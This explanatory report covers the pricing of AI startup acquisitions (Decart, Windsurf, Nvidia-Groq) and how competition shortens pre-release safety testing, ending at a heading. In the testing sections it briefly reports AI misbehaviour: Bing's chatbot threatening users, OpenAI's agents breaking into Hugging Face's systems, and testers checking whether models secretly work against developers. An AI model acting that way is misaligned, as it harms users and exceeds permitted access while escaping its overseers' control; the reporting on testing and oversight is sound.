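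The Justice Department opened an inquiry into Nvidia's deal with Groq shortly after it was made and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The public learned of this only on 9 September 2026, when the New York Times reported it, citing two unnamed people. Nvidia had by then employed Groq's leaders for about nine months. The two people said the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, and that it might find no wrongdoing.

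A fine would have to be large to discourage other buyers. The Legal 500 reports a $12 million penalty against Edwards and Genesis for breaking the premerger notice rules. That is less than a tenth of 1 percent of what Nvidia agreed to pay Groq. A buyer that expects to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from moving early would risk a fine of that size. Companies also settle most cases of this kind, and a settlement with Nvidia would not decide whether know-how is an asset.

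As of 26 November 2026, US authorities had taken no enforcement action against a license-and-hire deal, according to Mayer Brown. The FTC could settle whether companies must file notice of future deals by writing a rule, as it did for drug patents. It is already reconsidering the notice form, because a federal judge struck down the 2024 version, which required much more information. The government's appeal is on hold until 31 December, according to The National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. Restoring that form would not be enough, because it only determines what companies must report once they file, and the companies in license-and-hire deals maintain that they don't need to file.

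## Why the price of an AI company depends on the buyer

In 2026, Nvidia, Anthropic and Amazon reportedly priced the Israeli startup Decart at about $6 billion to $7.5 billion, after investors had valued it at almost $4 billion in May. Buyers can disagree this widely even with the same information, because each would use the startup differently and lose something different if a rival bought it.

### The parts of a reservation price

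A buyer's reservation price is the most it would pay before preferring to walk away. It has four parts:

reservation price = value of the company on its own + value it adds to this buyer's business + loss this buyer avoids by keeping it from the rival that would otherwise win − costs of integration and legal delay.

An AI company's value on its own is what its future profits would be worth if it stayed independent. This value is the same for every buyer, though their estimates of it may differ. The value the company adds to a buyer's business depends on what the buyer already owns. A tool that cuts computing costs by 5 percent is worth ten times as much to a buyer with a $50 billion computing bill as to one with a $5 billion bill.

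The loss a cloud company avoids by buying a startup depends on who else is bidding. The company may lose many customers if a competitor buys the startup, but none if an investment fund does. As in the talent-hoarding model, the avoided loss adds less to what the company will pay if the competitor might not get the startup anyway.

Integration costs include moving staff and rewriting software. Customers or suppliers may also leave because they distrust the new owner, as Scale AI's customers did after Meta's investment. Legal delay does the most harm when the technology will soon be out of date.

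A buyer needs to offer only slightly more than the next bidder, so it usually pays less than it would have been willing to. Outsiders can therefore infer from the sale price that the winner thought the company was worth at least that much, but not how much more it would have paid, or why.

### An auction in which the loser is harmed

Suppose a startup is worth $4 billion on its own. It would add $1 billion to buyer A's business and $2 billion to buyer B's, and A would lose $2 billion if B got it. Before accounting for integration and delay, B would bid up to $6 billion and A up to $7 billion, so A would win at just above $6 billion.

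The startup is worth only $5 billion to A in use, so by that measure A overpays by about $1 billion. A still does better by buying it, because letting B win would have cost A $2 billion. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the result changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | A's limit | B's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loses 2 if B wins | 7 | 6 | A wins just above 6 |
| A loses nothing if B wins | 5 | 6 | B wins just above 5 |
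| A loses 2 if B wins, but merger review costs A 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 | B wins just above 5.5 |
| Each loses 2 if the other wins | 7 | 8 | B wins just above 7 |

When only A fears losing the startup, A buys it even though B could make better use of it. The startup's owners gain about $1 billion from A's fear. When both buyers fear losing, the owners gain still more, and B also pays more than it would gain from using the startup. Delay can reverse the outcome, which is one reason buyers like the faster license-and-hire deals.

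Economists have studied auctions like this since the 1990s. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) analyzed sales in which losing bidders are harmed by an amount that depends on who wins. They found that a seller can collect money even from bidders who get nothing, and that if the harm is large enough, the seller earns the most by not selling at all.

Suppose two hostile countries each value a weapon at $1 billion, and each would lose $5 billion if the other got it. A seller can charge one country at most $6 billion for the weapon. But it can collect $10 billion by charging each country $5 billion for a promise to sell to neither, and threatening to sell to the other if one refuses. Startup owners could hardly do this openly, because competition authorities would probably object to rivals paying to keep a company off the market. But they can make a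 milder threat by telling one bidder that its competitor is interested.

A company that fears a rival's purchase may still do best by not bidding. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows that this can happen even though the rival's purchase would hurt the company whether or not it bid. Suppose A and B would use a startup about equally well, and each would be hurt if the other bought it. A third company, C, would make slightly better use of it and would hurt nobody. If A bids high, B may bid higher to stop A, and A is hurt when B wins. If A doesn't bid, B has no reason to pay more than the startup is worth to it in use, so C can outbid it. A cloud company's decision not to bid is therefore weak evidence that it didn't care who won.

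### What different kinds of buyers pay

Research on takeovers distinguishes between strategic buyers, which run businesses related to the target, and financial buyers, such as private equity funds, which mostly buy companies to sell them later at a profit. *Strategic and Financial Bidders in Takeover Auctions* (Gorbenko and Malenko, 2014) used bids from past company auctions to estimate the most that each bidder would have paid. Strategic bidders placed a higher value on the typical target, but financial bidders did so for 22.4 percent of targets, mainly mature companies that were performing poorly.

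Strategic bidders also varied more in what they would pay than financial bidders did, which fits the idea that the price depends on what each buyer already owns. Two funds would use a company in much the same way, but Amazon and Anthropic would not. The study covered ordinary takeovers, not AI startups, and it did not separate the value of using a company from the value of keeping it from a rival.

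*Why Do Private Acquirers Pay So Little Compared to Public Acquirers?* (2008), by Leonce Bargeron, Frederik Schlingemann, René Stulz and Chad Zutter, found that companies listed on the stock exchange paid shareholders a 63 percent higher premium over the target's earlier market price than private equity firms did. If a private equity firm paid $130 for a share that had traded at $100, a listed company would have paid about $149.

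Listed companies may pay more partly because they can do more with a target. But the gap was largest when the listed company's managers owned few of its shares, which suggests that managers may also overpay when they are spending other people's money. A high price from a technology company can have either cause, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

### How Decart came to be sold

Three Israeli engineers, Dean and Orian Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev, founded Decart in 2023. The company's Optimization Stack software helps AI models run efficiently on different makers' chips. Decart also developed its own AI models, which edit live video, for instance to show a shopper wearing a dress she hasn't tried on, and generate simulated surroundings for games and robots.

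In May 2026 Decart raised $300 million in a funding round that Nvidia joined as a new investor. The round valued the company at almost $4 billion, up from $3.1 billion the previous August. Nvidia then considered buying the whole company. According to Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, it reportedly offered about $7 billion.

By August, Decart was negotiating with Anthropic. Doan, Gould and colleagues (2026) reported in *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion* that the chip software could help Anthropic serve more customers with the computing power it had. Decart's staff would have joined Anthropic's inference team (inference means running a trained model for users), and Anthropic would have paid in its own shares. The two companies signed a non-binding letter of intent, but the talks ended in early September.

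Amazon was next, negotiating to buy the AI startup Decart for around $7 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Business Times' *Amazon is in talks to buy US$7 billion AI startup Decart* relayed in October. Amazon announced the deal on 23 November without giving a price. NDTV Profit's *Amazon to Pay About $7.5 Billion For Decart AI Assets* cited a person familiar with the deal who put the price at about $7.5 billion.

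The reported price is nearly 90 percent above Decart's May valuation of $4 billion, which included models that Amazon is not buying. If those models accounted for $1 billion of the valuation, Amazon would be paying two and a half times the May value of what it is buying. Nobody has published such a breakdown, and the models may have been worth very little.

### What the chip software is worth to Amazon

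Customers can currently use Amazon's Trainium chips only by renting them through AWS. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, plans to start selling the chips to other data-centre builders in 2027. To win these customers from Nvidia, Amazon must persuade them that moving their models to Trainium won't take months of engineering, and Decart's software makes that move easier.

Amazon and Decart began working together in 2025, and Decart got early access to Trainium3, the latest version of Amazon's chip, after meeting senior AWS engineers, according to The Free Press Journal. In December 2025, Amazon (2025) claimed that Decart was generating live video on Trainium3 four times as fast as on graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells, at half the cost. The claim was an advertisement and covered only one use. CTech's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*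 described Decart as one of Amazon's largest AI customers as a result. If Decart's engineers can get results like that, Amazon has a reason to want them to do the same for others.

The software is also worth more to a company with more chips. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $18 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. If Decart's software let Anthropic do the same work with 5 percent less computing, it would save about $900 million a year. If a quarter of Amazon's planned $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 went into AI capacity that the software could improve, a 5 percent saving would come to $2.75 billion. The 5 percent and the quarter are illustrative, but Amazon would save more than Anthropic under almost any similar assumptions.

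Some of the price may reflect what Amazon would have lost if Nvidia had bought Decart. Nvidia benefits when customers find it hard to leave its chips, so it would have had little reason to keep improving software that runs well on Trainium. For the same reason, keeping the software from Amazon may have been worth a good deal to Nvidia.

But by November, Nvidia was probably less likely to buy Decart. It was buying Hugging Face, which Globes thought might have ended its interest in Decart. If Amazon thought so too, it was paying mainly for what it could do with Decart's software and team.

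Amazon probably also had lower integration costs than Anthropic. Its chip division, Annapurna Labs, began as an Israeli startup that Amazon bought about ten years ago for $375 million. Nafea Bshara, the Israeli who heads the division's engineering, led the purchase of Decart, according to Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026). Decart's engineers can join a division with long-standing ties to Israel, whereas Anthropic wanted them in San Francisco.

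### Where the reports conflict

Reports differ on who ended the talks between Anthropic and Decart. Mint's *Anthropic walks away from $6 billion deal with Israeli AI startup Decart* relays Bloomberg's report that Anthropic decided against the purchase after due diligence, the buyer's inspection of a target's technology, contracts and accounts. In Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition*, sources close to Decart say that Anthropic was enthusiastic about the technology, but that the founders refused to move the centre of operations to San Francisco.

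In November Globes added that Anthropic had wanted to close the Israeli development centre and dismiss anyone who would not relocate. It also cited concern that most of Decart's staff served in the Israeli army reserve, and pressure from employees for tougher terms, though it did not make clear whether they were Anthropic's employees or Decart's.

These accounts imply different prices for Decart. If the inspection disappointed Anthropic, Decart may be worth less than Amazon thinks. If the obstacle was the move, the technology may be as good as Amazon hopes, and Anthropic merely had higher integration costs than Amazon would. Decart's side had a reason to prefer the account about the move, because a failed inspection would make it harder for the startup to attract another buyer than a refused offer would.

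Reports also differ on whether anyone outbid Nvidia. Globes wrote that Decart turned down Nvidia's offer of about $7 billion to negotiate with Anthropic. The Free Press Journal cited reports that Nvidia's talks fell apart after higher offers emerged, but the only competing figure it gave for that period was Anthropic's $6 billion. Both accounts could be right if Decart's founders valued Anthropic's shares at the price they hoped the shares would soon reach. They expected Anthropic's stock-market listing to double the offer's value to $12 billion within weeks.

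The interest of other reported bidders is even less certain. Reports in August named SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius as possible buyers, but Elon Musk called the report about SpaceX "fake news".

Whether Amazon's purchase needs merger review is also disputed. ABC Money's *Amazon Decart Deal* argues that Amazon structured the deal to avoid review, and notes that the company filed no document about it with the American stock-market regulator. But that document would have been for Amazon's shareholders. Companies send merger notices to the competition authorities, which keep them confidential, so we can't tell from the missing document whether Amazon avoided review.

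Amazon says that closing the deal depends on regulatory approval, according to Israel National News' *Amazon announces $7.5 billion deal for Israeli AI technology*. Amazon would also find it harder to argue that it acquired no assets, because it is buying the software outright. But it hasn't named the authorities whose approval it needs.

### Cash in January or money over five years

The reported $7.5 billion covers several kinds of payment. Decart's investors will get cash when the deal closes, which the companies expect in January 2027. The three founders own about 64 percent of Decart, a share worth about $4.8 billion. They must work at Amazon for five years to receive all of it, and most of the money comes in the later years.

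That delay lowers the value of the deal. The actual payment schedule is not public, but suppose the founders get 10 percent of their $4.8 billion after each of the first two years, 20 percent after the third, and 30 percent after each of the last two. Discounted at 10 percent a year, these payments are worth about $3.4 billion today. Adding $2.7 billion for everyone else brings the total to about $6.1 billion, even if everyone else is paid at once.

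Some of the money the founders receive is pay for their work. If Dean Leitersdorf left after a year, Amazon would keep the software but would not owe him the full amount. American accounting rules generally count payments that a seller forfeits by leaving as wages, not as part of the purchase price. The $4.8 billion therefore covers both Decart's technology and five years of its founders' labour, in unknown proportions.

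Even the terms of Amazon's deal for Decart are uncertain. On the day of the announcement, one Globes article said that Amazon would pay in shares and that the payments depended on specific targets, while another said that founders and employees would be paid regardless of targets. JNS's *Amazon announces acquisition of Israeli AI startup Decart for $7.5 billion* describes a mix of cash, shares and milestone payments. The difference matters to the founders because targets would make them share the risk that the software disappoints Amazon. If the payments depend only on staying, they bear little of that risk.

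Anthropic's offer in shares spread the risk differently. *Strategic Decisions in Takeover Auctions* (Eckbo, Malenko and Thorburn, 2020), a review of takeover research, finds that bidders tend to pay in shares when they worry that the target knows more about its own flaws than they do. A seller who accepts the buyer's shares loses some money if the target turns out badly. This gives the buyer strong protection when two companies of equal size merge.

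Paying in shares would have given Anthropic almost no protection against overpaying for Decart. Shares worth $6 billion at the May valuation of $965 billion are about 0.6 percent of Anthropic. If Decart had turned out to be worthless, its former owners would have borne only about $37 million of the $6 billion loss. Anthropic more likely wanted to save its cash for computing, or thought that its shares would appeal to sellers just before its listing.

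### What Anthropic's shares would have been worth

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78. On the first day of trading, they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Decart's founders would have owned many of those shares if they had sold to Anthropic.

Globes calculated that the $6 billion in shares would have grown to $7.26 billion, about the same as Amazon's price. It reasoned that the listing had valued Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. But that 14 percent increase would make the shares worth $6.84 billion. The valuation would have to be about $1.17 trillion for them to be worth $7.26 billion.

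A bigger problem is that the May valuation and the $1.1 trillion valuation count different shares. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the $1.1 trillion left out stock options and restricted stock, and including them made the company worth $1.5 trillion at the listing price. The May valuation implies about 16.4 billion shares, while $1.1 trillion at $83 a share implies only 13.3 billion, so the May figure evidently included many shares that the $1.1 trillion left out.

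The calculation should compare the price of one share on each date. Using the larger valuation for both dates would still be wrong, because a company's total value also rises when it sells new shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and sells another 20 at the same price. Its total value rises from $1,000 to $1,200, but the shares of someone who already owned ten are still worth $100.

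Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* puts the May price at $58.90, adjusted for September's ten-for-one split. This matches the pre-split price of $589.01 in Forge's *Anthropic stock*. At $58.90 a share, a $6 billion offer would have amounted to about 102 million shares. The table shows the value of those shares at later prices, assuming their number stayed fixed.

| Date and source of the price | Price per share | Value of 102 million shares |
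|---|---|---|
| May funding round | $58.90 | $6.0bn |
| Staff share grants after 30 June | About $64 | $6.5bn |
| Board's estimate for 30 September | $71.43 | $7.3bn |
| Listing price | $83.00 | $8.5bn |
| Close on the first day of trading | $97.17 | $9.9bn |

The two middle prices are Protos' calculations from Anthropic's prospectus. They suggest the offer was already worth more than $6 billion when the companies were negotiating in August. By the first day's close, the shares would have been worth about $2.4 billion more than Amazon's reported price.

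The founders could not have collected that amount on the day. They would have had to wait until the end of a lock-up period, during which early shareholders may not sell, and the price could have fallen before then. The price had already been very hard to predict. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and that some valued it at $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell in November.

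Globes considers Amazon's deal better for Decart's investors because it pays cash in January, which is a fair judgment for someone who dislikes risk. If founders and employees own about 70 percent of Decart, as Globes reports, the investors will get around $2.25 billion. They would have had $2.5 billion in Anthropic shares at the listing price, or almost $3 billion at the first day's close.

If Anthropic's executives also expected its shares to double after the listing, they were offering stock they believed would soon be worth $12 billion. They might have been willing to pay $6 billion for Decart but not $12 billion. No report gives this as the reason the talks failed, though Globes mentions speculation that Anthropic was wary of so large a move before going public.

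### How three companies priced Windsurf

Decart's bidders mostly wanted the same software and engineers. Windsurf, an American startup that made an AI coding tool, attracted three companies that wanted different things from it.

In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy all of Windsurf for about $3 billion. The deal never closed, and OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired in July. Within hours, Google announced that it had hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers. Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for the hires and a non-exclusive license to some of Windsurf's technology, and took no shares.

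Three days later Cognition, the startup behind the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf: the product, the brand, the customers and most of the staff. Windsurf then had annual recurring revenue of $82 million and more than 350 business customers. Cognition did not disclose the price, but the press later reported it as about $250 million.

| Buyer | What it wanted | Reported price |
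|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The whole company | $3bn, not completed |
| Google | The founders, some researchers and a license | $2.4bn |
| Cognition | The product, brand, customers and remaining staff | About $250m |

Google's and Cognition's payments add up to around $2.65 billion, a little less than OpenAI had agreed to pay for all of Windsurf. Google paid nearly ten times as much as Cognition, although it got none of Windsurf's customers or revenue. It already had models, data centres and business customers, and it wanted people who could build a better coding tool. Cognition had a coding agent but far fewer customers than Google, so it gained more than Google would have from Windsurf's sales team and contracts.

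Some of Google's payment was for the founders' future work, as in Decart's case. TechCrunch reported that half of the $2.4 billion went to investors and half to pay packages for about 40 people who moved. If so, Google paid an average of about $30 million each to hire them, with a large part of the total going to the founders.

Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's technology, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI did not want that license to cover Windsurf's technology. Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, a competing coding tool, so if it could use Windsurf's technology, the purchase would have strengthened a rival as well as OpenAI. Google and Cognition did not have this problem. Anthropic's restrictions on Windsurf's use of Claude also made the product less valuable under OpenAI's ownership.

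The low price Cognition paid for Windsurf is harder to interpret. It was about three times Windsurf's annual revenue, while SpaceX agreed to pay roughly 15 times annual revenue for Cursor. But Windsurf had just lost its founders, and its remaining employees and customers had good reason to leave, so it could not wait months for a better offer. Another buyer might have paid much more for the business a week earlier.

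### Value to the buyer, timing or overpayment

Amazon's timing may help explain why it offered more for Decart than Anthropic had. Software that helps outside customers use Trainium is worth more to Amazon shortly before it starts selling the chips than it was a year earlier. The higher offer probably doesn't reflect a change in the overall market. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 11 percent between early October and Anthropic's listing, according to WGCU, while the reported price of Decart rose from about $7 billion to $7.5 billion over roughly the same period.

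Overpayment is a more serious possibility. When several bidders guess the value of the same thing, the one that guesses too high tends to win, which economists call the winner's curse. Suppose Decart was worth $6 billion to each of three bidders, but they estimated $5 billion, $6 billion and $7.5 billion. The highest bidder would win and pay more than $6 billion, and outsiders might wrongly conclude that the startup suited it best. If Anthropic did withdraw because of what it found in due diligence, that would be a reason to suspect overpayment here.

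Amazon had some protection against this mistake because it had worked with Decart for more than a year and could see how Decart's software ran on Amazon's chips. It had less protection against paying more than it needed to. Nvidia and Anthropic had both dropped out, and there is no public evidence that anyone else was close to offering $7 billion. The five-year terms may partly explain the high price, since a buyer can promise more when it pays later and only to founders who stay.

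It may never become clear whether the purchase paid off. Amazon was worth about $2.7 trillion when it announced the deal, so even a total loss on Decart would be less than 0.3 percent of that. Sales of Trainium to other companies would be a better measure, but they will also depend on the chip's price, how many Amazon can make, and what Nvidia does.

Measuring what a company is worth to each buyer would require several firm offers for the same assets, made at the same time and in the same form of payment. Neither sale met these conditions. Anthropic and Amazon offered different kinds of payment, Amazon did not take Decart's models, and Google and Cognition bought different parts of Windsurf. The best evidence is a drawback that only one bidder faced. OpenAI would have had to share Windsurf's technology with Microsoft, and Anthropic, if Decart's side is right, would have lost engineers who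 refused to leave Israel. Those drawbacks would have lowered what OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to pay even if every bidder had agreed on the value of the technology.

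## How competition shortens the time before release

If an AI developer holds back a finished model for another month of tests, it loses a month of sales, and by then a competitor may have a better model. This pressure can shorten the time between finishing a model and releasing it, but it is hard to establish by how much, partly because a "fast" release can mean several things.

### How to measure the speed of a release

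Four measures are useful:

- how many days the developer spends on pre-release testing, meaning the tests for dangerous abilities and failures that it runs or commissions before users get the model
- how long outside testers have the model, and how much of it they can examine
- how long after the release the developer publishes its safety report, usually called a system card or model card
- how many people can use the model on the first day

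A company can release a model quickly and still test it carefully. Sixty testers working for five days put in as many hours as ten working for thirty, and a small update needs less checking than a new model. But some faults take time to find, no matter how many people are looking. One tester of OpenAI's GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing.

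| Release | Testing time | First users | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | Paying ChatGPT users, some software developers | Same day |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week for the final safety tests | Free and paying ChatGPT users, in stages | 87 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Not published | Paying subscribers, then everyone within a week | About three weeks later |
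| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Paying ChatGPT users | Same day |

The short testing times for GPT-4o and o3 come from press reports and cover different parts of the process, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

Anthropic has found that tight deadlines can make tests less thorough. Its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs, originally called for a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in 2024 because teams had been prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic had set the deadline itself, so this case doesn't show whether competition causes companies to rush their tests.

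### Bing and Bard

Google had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It presented the underlying model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but let only small groups try it. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told employees that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's, so Google had to move more cautiously.

On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, referring to Google, that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

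Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot both had problems quickly. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

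Some people had warned of these problems. In November 2022, a user of an earlier test version of Microsoft's chatbot complained on the company's support forum that it was rude. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding its model to Bing too quickly.

Google employees tried Bard before it opened to the public in March. According to Bloomberg, one called it "a pathological liar" and another said its advice on scuba diving could kill someone. Members of the team that assessed its risks concluded that it was not ready, but Bloomberg reported that their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai said senior managers made the decision after seeing the analysis, and that they chose a limited launch, which Google called an experiment.

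### When the launch date comes first

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI's executives wanted to go first, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had about a week to run tests under OpenAI's new safety framework, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

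The Wall Street Journal also reported that a later analysis found GPT-4o too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. In its safety report, published that August, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release. If that rating was right, longer testing would have helped OpenAI understand the model better but would not have stopped the release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The Decoder noted that OpenAI updated its safety framework shortly after these reports. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, also wrote that it had relatively little time to test o3. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

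Automation speeds up only some kinds of test. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires automated tests for every model it covers. OpenAI does slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, only if its safety advisers think the first results warrant them. It commits to outside evaluation only in some cases, and then only "when available and feasible". A developer in a hurry can therefore skip most of the slow tests without breaking such rules.

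Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, saying that the model was experimental and that Google had already tested it. Within a week, the model was free to use. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release and a fuller one later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise about openness it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul.

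Google may have finished testing before the release and written up the results afterwards, so a late report does not prove that the tests were short. But for those weeks, millions of people could use the model while outsiders had to trust that Google had tested it adequately.

### How many people get a model on the first day

The largest companies can release a model to millions of people at once. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI began giving all ChatGPT users access to GPT-5, at a time when about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. Microsoft added the model to its Copilot office assistant the same day.

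Some cloud contracts add to this pressure by tying a new model's release to its arrival on the partner's cloud. When several cloud companies sell the same models, each has a reason to offer a new one as soon as its rivals do. That makes it harder for a developer to release a model to a hundred customers first and wait before releasing it more widely.

A rare fault causes trouble more often when a model has more users. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one conversation out of a million. At 10,000 conversations a day, that happens about once every 100 days, but at 100 million a day, it happens about 100 times on the first day.

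### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 standard tests into an index of how capable each model is. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks each. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, ended after 98 days, on the day Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

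When leads are short, each week of testing takes up a larger share of the time a model could spend ahead. If a model is likely to lead for seven weeks, four more weeks of tests use up more than half of that time. GPT-4 had six months of testing. At the recent pace, the lead would change three or four times in that period.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times by Epoch's count, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini, and GPT-5 replaced OpenAI's o3-pro. Two months later, GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 by scoring 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch counts any increase as a new leader and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

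The count therefore overstates how often one company overtakes another. It probably also overstates what a developer loses by falling to second place, since few customers switch suppliers every seven weeks. But it shows that models now improve so quickly that a developer can lose its place by releasing a month or two late.

Companies may also time some launches to coincide with a rival's. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, but the shared date could be a coincidence. Epoch's index covers 168 models released in about three and a half years, and if their release dates were random, about 11 pairs would share a date. Reports of what executives wanted, as with GPT-4o, are better evidence than the dates alone.

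### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic both take competitors' behaviour into account, OpenAI's since April 2025. OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical capability opens new routes.

If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back that up.

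Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60 percent. The clause could allow OpenAI to lower its own rate to 70 percent. Someone planning an attack could already use the rival's model, so the extra harm might be small. But if OpenAI has many more users, many more people would have access to a weakly protected model.

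Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. The clause limits how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards, which must stay above those of the developer it is responding to. But if every company adopted the same rule, all of them could move toward the level of the least careful one. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under the clause so far.

Under another provision, which has drawn less attention, OpenAI's advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already create when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This can also lower the standard, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce it each time.

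In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after finding that its Astra model might have Critical cyberattack abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The 2025 text appears to be the latest published version, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the clause on rivals.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

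Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic still promises delays in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
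| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |

Neither promise applies when several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Competition creates the most pressure to hurry in that situation, which could easily arise if leads are as short as Epoch's count suggests. One careless competitor would be enough to release Anthropic from the second promise.

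Anthropic can still pause, and it says it would strongly consider doing so in cases the promises don't cover. If it justifies a decision largely by the risk from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Competition could also raise standards, because Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a release for that.

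Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports a second argument for the change. Under the old rules, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. The weaker promise may therefore lead to more honest risk reports, but it gives customers and the public less assurance that Anthropic will wait.

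### Testing in the second half of 2026

System cards usually don't say how long testing took, but for recent models the dates of public announcements give a rough upper limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's ability to carry out computer attacks before deploying it. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Unless those tests had started before OpenAI announced its plan, the outside testers had less than four weeks. That is longer than some testers got with o3, but much shorter than the testing of GPT-4.

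OpenAI also now does more of its checks before a model is finished. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. By November, a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before reaching customers, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains. The company says these requirements slow its releases.

Monitoring models during training can make the training take longer. OpenAI's new monitoring system for its most capable models needs about 20 percent more computing power, according to The Next Web. On the same chips, a training run that used to take 50 days would take about 60. Counting only the days between the end of training and the release would miss this extra time.

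Outside assessors are also getting longer access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four firms can examine source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models where their work requires it. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

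This is much more access than a few days with a nearly finished model. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessments also focus on training and internal use, so they may not delay any particular release.

In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and it counts 80 incidents that it says show a loss of control. Showing whether competition caused the incidents would require OpenAI's internal records.

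### The case for releasing early to a few people

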